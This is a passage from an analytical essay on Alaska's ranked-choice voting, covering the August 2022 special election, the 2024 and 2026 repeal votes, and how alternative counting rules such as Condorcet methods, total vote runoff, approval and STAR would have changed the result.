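A namesake with under 2 per cent is nonetheless the kind of spoiler that IRV handles well. He had the fewest first choices apart from the write-ins, so he would have been eliminated before any serious contender. A vote that ranked him first by mistake and the intended Sullivan second would then have transferred to the intended one. Under plurality that vote would have been lost, and people do try to exploit this. Hutchinson cites Axios's estimate that party-aligned groups spent over $16.5 million in the 2026 campaign promoting independent and third-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races.

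The protection helps only voters who also rank the right candidate. About 2,080 of the teacher's ballots ranked neither Peltola nor the senator, and some of those voters may have thought they had voted for the incumbent. Hutchinson concludes that Alaskans "knew what they were doing" because most of the teacher's voters who preferred Peltola also put the Democrat first for governor. That is good evidence about the 34 per cent who preferred Peltola, but not about the 43 per cent who ranked neither. In *A Quick Look at the First Ranked Ballots from Alaska* (Stewart, 2026), the political scientist Charles Stewart saw signs of perhaps some minor confusion, but too little to affect the outcome.

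Rankings could have changed the result if the race had stayed as close as it began. The morning after the election, Peltola led Senator Dan Sullivan by 626 first choices, and the Alaska Beacon's *Ranked choice voting may help Republican US Sen. Dan Sullivan, analysis finds* (2026) reported an analysis suggesting that transfers might save him. At the final transfer rates, Sullivan would have gained about 900 votes net. Had Peltola's lead stayed at 626, IRV would probably have re-elected him, whereas under plurality Heikes would have been a spoiler and Sullivan would have lost.

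### Two votes on repeal

Burlington dropped IRV after its spoiled election, and Alaska nearly did the same in November 2024. Philip Izon, a Wasilla resident, began the repeal effort after the 2022 election, according to the Juneau Empire's *Ranked choice voting repeal fails*. The measure led on election night but fell behind as later ballots came in. The state Republican Party requested a recount, which ended with 160,230 votes for repeal and 160,973 against, a margin of 743, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024).

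The repeal campaign grew partly out of Peltola's victory over two Republicans and partly out of the top-four primary, which let the moderate Republican senator Lisa Murkowski avoid a Republican-only primary. Supporters of repeal called the system confusing and open to manipulation. Its defenders outspent them by about 100 to 1 and won by only 0.2 points, so the result was hardly a strong endorsement. Voters used the system to elect Begich on the same day.

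A second attempt at repeal in 2026 failed by a much wider margin. In the 13 November count, 53.5 per cent of votes were against repeal, a lead of 18,655 votes. Huang gives the result with all votes counted as 54 to 46. Bohrer (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* that Trump opposed the voting system and Elon Musk gave money to the repeal side.

The spoiler argument had changed by then. Percival writes that repeal supporters pointed to longshots reaching the general election and stronger candidates quitting after the primary. Both complaints are more about the top-four primary, which decides who gets onto the ballot, than about how votes are counted. When the campaign group Repeal Now did bring up August 2022, in the slides for *Repeal of Ranked Choice Voting*, it argued that officials had "thrown out" nearly 15,000 votes and that Peltola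 won although 60 per cent of voters had put someone from another party first. Palin and Tom Cotton had made the same arguments within days of the result, and these arguments are weaker than the one based on Begich's head-to-head wins.

Neither vote was on IRV alone. Both measures would also have abolished the open primary, and the 2026 one would have repealed rules on disclosing campaign donors. Opinion had also become more divided by party. Partway through the 2026 count, about one in eight ballots that ranked Sullivan first were against repeal, and Alaska News' *Ranked-choice repeal trails, with less crossover voting than in 2024* (2026) found that fewer voters had crossed party lines than two years before. In a year when Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat, this increase in party-line voting might alone explain much of the shift.

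The August 2022 election was an awkward argument for repeal because the measures would have brought back party primaries and plurality general elections, which would probably have elected Peltola too.

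## Counting rules that remove the effect and what they give up

Several other counting rules would have elected Begich from the August 2022 ballots. Some use the same ranked ballots and change only how officials decide which candidate to eliminate. Approval voting and STAR voting need a different kind of ballot, so anyone estimating their results has to guess how Alaskans would have filled it in.

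### Changing who goes out first

The smallest change is a bottom-two runoff. Officials count as they do now, but when nobody has a majority, they compare the two candidates with the fewest votes head to head on all the ballots and eliminate the loser. In August 2022 the bottom two were Palin and Begich. Begich beat Palin head to head, so she would have been eliminated, and he would then have beaten Peltola by 8,408 votes. A Condorcet winner always wins under this rule, because a candidate is eliminated only after losing a head-to-head contest.

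A week before Alaska's November 2022 election, the economist Eric Maskin and the election-law scholar Edward Foley proposed a different fix in the *Washington Post*. Under the total vote runoff of Maskin and Foley (2022), in *Alaska’s ranked-choice voting is flawed. But there’s an easy fix*, officials eliminate the candidate with the lowest score across all the rankings. Foley (2023), in *Total Vote Runoff*, sets out the scoring. With three candidates, a ballot gives two votes to its first choice and one to its second. If a voter ranks only one candidate, the other two get half a vote each. The Alaska ballots give these totals:

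| | First choices, doubled | Second choices | Half-votes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | 107,620 | 81,456 | 22,509.5 | 211,585.5 |
| Peltola | 151,598 | 19,119 | 16,281 | 186,998 |
| Palin | 117,946 | 31,698 | 17,518.5 | 167,162.5 |

Palin is eliminated, and Begich again beats Peltola. This rule also protects every Condorcet winner. A candidate's total is the sum of their votes in all their head-to-head contests, with a voter who ranked neither candidate counting as half a vote for each. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so their total is above average and can't be the lowest.

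Without half-votes, the Condorcet winner can be eliminated first. Suppose 33 voters rank only A, 33 rank only B, 17 rank C > A > B and 17 rank C > B > A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating both A and B by 34 to 33. Without half-votes, C has 68 points and A and B have 83 each, so C is eliminated first. With half-votes, C has 101 and A and B have 99.5 each.

Theorists call elimination by lowest ranking score Baldwin's rule. Foley's version also stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first choices. Stopping early can't change the winner, because that candidate beats every remaining rival head to head.

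Officials could also skip elimination and elect the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, in this case Begich. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, suggest a general election with three candidates and a ballot on which voters choose one candidate from each pair. Everyone could then see the results of all three contests on election night.

Direct election needs a back-up rule for majority cycles. Foley and Maskin expect it to matter little, since a Condorcet winner existed in all 100 state and federal ranked elections in Maine and Alaska with three or more candidates. When there is a cycle, though, the back-up rule can decide the seat. These are the results for the last three candidates in the Minneapolis Ward 2 race of 2021:

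| Rule | How it settles the cycle | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRV | Gordon has the fewest votes and goes out | Worlobah |
| Bottom-two runoff | Worlobah loses to Gordon and goes out | Arab |
| Total vote runoff | Gordon has the lowest total, 8,839, and goes out | Worlobah |
| Minimax | Arab's worst defeat, by 19 votes, is the narrowest | Arab |
| Black's rule | Arab has the highest total, 9,018 | Arab |

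### Approval and STAR voting on the Alaska ballots

Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under STAR ("score then automatic runoff"), they give each candidate zero to five stars. The two candidates with the most stars go into a runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for whichever of the two the voter scored higher.

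Clelland estimated both results from the cast vote record. For approval voting, Clelland assumed that the 56,309 people who ranked one candidate would vote only for that candidate. The other 132,273 would vote for their first choice, might vote for their second, and would not vote for their third. This gives wide ranges:

| | Fewest approvals | Most approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | 53,810 | 135,266 |
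| Peltola | 75,799 | 94,918 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 90,671 |

Any of the three could win. Even Palin, the Condorcet loser, could win if most of Begich's Republican-leaning supporters also voted for her and few other people voted for a second candidate.

To narrow the range, Clelland assumed that the same share of voters in every group would approve their second choice. If that share is *p*, Begich overtakes Peltola when

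53,810 + 81,456*p* > 75,799 + 19,119*p*,

which means *p* has to be above about 0.353. Clelland gives the threshold as about 1.36 approvals per ballot. In 2021, St. Louis held six approval primaries with exactly three candidates, and voters approved an average of only 1.1 or 1.2. Clelland therefore thought it likely, though far from certain, that Peltola would still have won.

The race is closer than that comparison suggests, because the 1.36 threshold is averaged only over people who ranked a second choice. Averaged over all 188,582 ballots, as the St. Louis figures are, the threshold is about 1.25. On these assumptions, Peltola is still slightly more likely to win.

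The equal shares are also unrealistic, as Clelland acknowledges. Palin's supporters had more reason to also approve Begich than Peltola's did. If 21,990 of the 34,049 Palin–Begich–Peltola voters (65 per cent) had approved Begich and nobody else had approved a second choice, he would have won by one vote. Under IRV, 7.6 per cent of these voters would have been enough to elect him, but approval voting would have let them elect him while still voting for Palin.

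STAR favours Begich much more. Clelland assumed that everyone would give five stars to their favourite and none to their last choice, and that those who ranked all three candidates would give their second choice between one and four. If each candidate gets the same average score from the voters who ranked them second, Begich always reaches the runoff, where he beats Peltola. He also reaches it if the voters who ranked him second give him at least 1.88 stars on average, whatever scores the others get.

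For Peltola to win, Palin would have to outscore Begich. If everyone who ranked Begich second gave him one star, Palin would need an average of about 1.76 stars from those who ranked her second. That is possible, but it requires Peltola's and Palin's supporters to score Begich equally low. Clelland concluded that Begich would almost certainly have won.

The same method clearly favours Peltola in November 2022. She beats Begich and Palin head to head, with about 55 per cent against each, so she was the Condorcet winner, and on Clelland's assumptions she can't lose under STAR. Under approval voting, Palin can't catch her, and to beat her Begich would need more than three-quarters of voters with a second choice to approve that choice too.

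### What a second choice can cost

IRV protects the Condorcet winner less well than these rules do, but unlike them, it guarantees later-no-harm, which means that ranking a second choice can't hurt a voter's first choice. In August, 47,407 Peltola supporters ranked Begich second without hurting her. Under a bottom-two runoff, their rankings would have kept Begich in the race, and he would have beaten Peltola unless 37,600 of them had left him off their ballots.

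Burying is a more efficient tactic. It means ranking a strong rival falsely low, and here it would mean Peltola supporters putting Palin second and Begich last. Each such ballot cuts Begich's lead over Palin by two votes, so 18,800 of them would have put Palin ahead. Palin would then beat Begich, Begich would beat Peltola, and Peltola would beat Palin. Who wins this cycle depends on the rule and on how many of the 47,407 take part:

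| Rule | Begich wins | Palin wins | Peltola wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom-two runoff | Up to 18,799 | Never | 18,800 or more |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise IRV | Up to 18,799 | Never | 18,800 or more |
| Total vote runoff | Up to 19,835 | 19,836 to 24,587 | 24,588 or more |
| Minimax, by margin of defeat | Up to 21,419 | 21,420 or more | Never |
| Black's rule | Up to 22,211 | 22,212 or more | Never |

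The two rules closest to IRV are the easiest to exploit on these ballots. Under them, about 40 per cent of the group could have elected Peltola, and more could have joined in without harm. The hybrid in the second row did very well on average in Green-Armytage and colleagues' simulations, but that does not guarantee protection in every election.

Under the other rules, voters who bury Begich risk electing Palin, their last choice. Foley and Maskin use this election to show that Black's rule can reward burying. In their example, 12 per cent of all voters bury Begich, and Peltola wins with 200.5 points to Palin's 200. That half-point lead comes from rounding the ballot percentages. On the exact counts, Palin's score passes Peltola's before Begich's falls below Peltola's, so no number of these voters could have elected Peltola by burying him.

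How a rule measures a defeat can matter as much as the choice of rule. The minimax row uses the margin of defeat, but McCune and colleagues use the number of votes cast against a candidate. Under their version, burying elects Peltola once 24,242 people do it.

Foley and Maskin describe a back-up rule, worked out by Maskin and Robinette, that would defeat the tactic. Each candidate gets a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put them first, counting only rankings that at least 5 per cent of voters cast. Begich scores three, because enough of his supporters ranked Palin second, Peltola second or nobody second for each ranking to count. Palin scores two. If Peltola's supporters create a cycle by burying Begich, the rule drops Palin, and Begich then beats Peltola however many of her supporters bury him. The drawback is that officials would have to explain an unfamiliar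 score whose cutoff its designers chose by looking at Maine and Alaska ballots.

Foley had earlier argued that total vote runoff resists strategic voting, but his examples mostly concern voters who rank only their favourite. Suppose a hard-line Republican has *m* per cent of first choices from voters who rank nobody else, while every Democrat ranks the traditional Republican second and every traditional Republican ranks the hard-liner second. The traditional Republican's total then exceeds the hard-liner's by 100 − 2.5*m*, so this tactic can't eliminate the traditional Republican if *m* is below 40. The argument is correct, but it doesn't cover burying by Democrats, which could have worked in Alaska.

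Nobody knows how many voters would bury a candidate. In Alaska, Democrats would have needed to know beforehand that Begich was the main threat, and a campaign would have had to persuade tens of thousands of them to rank Palin second. McCune and colleagues think candidates might well encourage burying or short ballots under a Condorcet rule.

IRV guarantees that ranking a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice. This removes one reason to leave candidates off the ballot, but many voters still leave them off. By Clelland's count, 31 per cent of Peltola's supporters ranked neither Republican in August 2022, and 51 per cent ranked neither in November.

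### Which rules make it safe to put a favourite first

Approval voting satisfies the favourite betrayal criterion because, if a voter has already approved a compromise candidate, also approving the favourite can change the result only by electing the favourite. Small calls this weak protection, because it works by letting the voter support both equally. The voter still faces a hard choice, since approving the compromise may defeat the favourite.

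Small also looked for rules under which a voter never needs to rank anyone level with the favourite. One is antiplurality voting, in which each ballot gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last. A first place is then worth no more than a second, so the protection has little practical value.

Condorcet rules fail the test. Take this election:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
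| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | C | A | B |
| 39 | B | C | A |
| 20 | A | B | C |

A beats B by 61 to 39, B beats C by 59 to 41, and C beats A by 80 to 20. Minimax, Black's rule and a bottom-two runoff all elect C, the last choice of the 20 voters who rank A first. If 12 of them rank B first instead, B beats A by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so their second choice wins. They can't get this result while keeping A first, because their only other complete ranking, A > C > B, helps C. IRV would have elected B on the honest ballots, since A would have been eliminated and its 20 votes transferred to B.

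Total vote runoff elects B here too, but with other ballots an honest ranking can still backfire. Suppose 15 voters rank A > B > C, 33 rank A > C > B, 40 rank B > C > A and 12 rank C > A > B. B has the lowest total, 95, and is eliminated, and C then beats A by 52 to 48. If three of the first 15 voters instead rank B > A > C, C has the lowest total and is eliminated, and A beats B by 57 to 43. Those three voters get their favourite, A, elected by ranking it second.

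STAR has the same weakness as IRV, because a voter's favourite can take a runoff place from a compromise candidate who would have done better in the runoff. Giving both candidates five stars doesn't change the gap between their totals, so if the favourite is two stars ahead on the other ballots, the voter has to score the compromise above the favourite to get the compromise into the runoff.

### Whether Begich should have won

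Foley and Maskin argue for Begich on the basis of majority rule, since he won both head-to-head contests. They add that he was a compromise between two more polarising candidates, and that voters' opinions of a candidate who is not going to win shouldn't decide between the other two. In Alaska, if the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had moved Palin to last, IRV would have elected Begich, even though none of them would have changed their minds about Begich and Peltola.

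*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) defends Peltola's win. Two of its four authors worked for FairVote, and a third for another group that promotes ranked ballots. The paper also starts from majorities in pairs, but when it compares two candidates, it sets aside any ballot that prefers a third candidate who finished above the lower of the two. It calls the remaining ballots core support.

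| Contest | Ballots they set aside | Core support | All ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peltola v Begich | Palin first | Peltola 75,799 to 53,810 | Begich 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Palin v Begich | Peltola first | Palin 58,973 to 53,810 | Begich 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola v Palin | None | Peltola 91,266 to 86,026 | Peltola 91,266 to 86,026 |

Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only rule whose full order of finish always agrees with these comparisons. They justify leaving ballots out on grounds of freedom of association, as when a party lets only its members vote in its primary. On this view, Republicans may choose between Palin and Begich without Democrats, and voters who oppose Trump may choose between Begich and Peltola without Trump's supporters. Begich's voters get a say between Palin and Peltola because he finished below both. They also seemed readier to back someone else,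 since 79 per cent ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 per cent of Peltola's voters and 64 per cent of Palin's.

This explains clearly what IRV measures, but I don't think it gives an independent reason to prefer it. IRV's elimination order determines whose ballots to set aside, so the criterion restates the rule. The primary is also a poor comparison, because Alaska no longer had party primaries and the August vote was a general election to choose a representative for the whole state. Setting aside every Palin ballot removes 31 per cent of the voters from the contest between Begich and Peltola, although the winner would represent them too.

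The argument from first choices is stronger when it concerns how much a second choice means. Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola depends on rankings that don't show whether a Palin voter liked him or merely disliked Peltola more. Peltola had 21,989 more first choices than Begich. A state can reasonably give first choices extra weight, but it should then tell voters that a second choice may never count.

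### Whether other rules would elect more moderate winners

Concern about polarisation is another argument for Condorcet rules. In the 2022 Alaska races that Atkinson, Foley and Ganz reviewed, the eliminated candidates were centrists rather than fringe candidates, and in one of the three races the most representative candidate lost (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2024).

To see whether this would happen elsewhere, Atkinson and colleagues simulated elections in every state. They used survey answers about party loyalty to place voters on a line, with strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other and those who leaned toward neither party in the middle. Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter than IRV winners, especially in states with two large opposing camps.

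McCune and colleagues changed the survey question, because a strong Democrat isn't always far to the left, and then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how much farther from the median the average IRV winner stood than the average Condorcet winner, in four-candidate races with polarised electorates:

| What voters do | All states | Alaska |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank everyone, knowing where each candidate stands | 41% | 36% |
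| Misjudge where candidates stand | 40% | 34% |
| Stay at home if no candidate is close enough | 30% | 27% |
| Rank fewer names, at random | 18% | 15% |
| Leave off candidates who are too far away | 3% | 9% |
| Misjudge, stay at home and leave off distant candidates | 6% | 23% |

Short ballots narrow the gap much less when voters stop ranking at a random point than when they leave off distant candidates. McCune and colleagues don't know which is closer to what people do. Most Alaskans who ranked one candidate told pollsters they liked only that one, which suggests that distance matters more. But the gap in Alaska is still 23 per cent in the most realistic model, so the national average is a poor reason to dismiss the problem there.

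Condorcet rules may not be the best choice for electing moderates either. Under the most realistic model, the Borda count elected the most moderate winners in 21 states and the Bucklin rule did in 29. Bucklin adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until a majority of voters support a candidate. In August 2022 it would have elected Begich, whom 135,266 voters ranked first or second. But both rules also let a second choice hurt a voter's first choice.

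A rule may affect how candidates campaign as well as who wins. In *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, Ogren (2023) simulated elections, made some voters like a candidate slightly more or less, and checked whether the result changed. Under IRV, candidates gained from appealing to a wider range of voters than under plurality, but they gained far more from their own base than from opponents. Condorcet rules and STAR spread incentives most evenly across voters.

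To see why, suppose a voter prefers C to A to B. Under IRV, persuading this voter to rank B above A helps B only if C is eliminated first. Under a Condorcet rule such as minimax, it gives B another vote against A regardless of what happens to C. In Ogren's study, the differences between the rules were smaller when voters were strategic.

None of these simulations shows who would run. Foley and Maskin argue that real IRV elections make the rule look better than it is, because centrists who expect to lose don't stand. Their example is Rob Portman, the Republican senator from Ohio who retired in 2022. Under the voter preferences they assume, Portman would have beaten both major-party candidates head to head but been eliminated first under IRV, with 16 per cent of first choices. The scenario is plausible, but the preferences are invented. McCune and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that candidates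 under a Condorcet rule might move so close to the middle that voters could hardly tell them apart.
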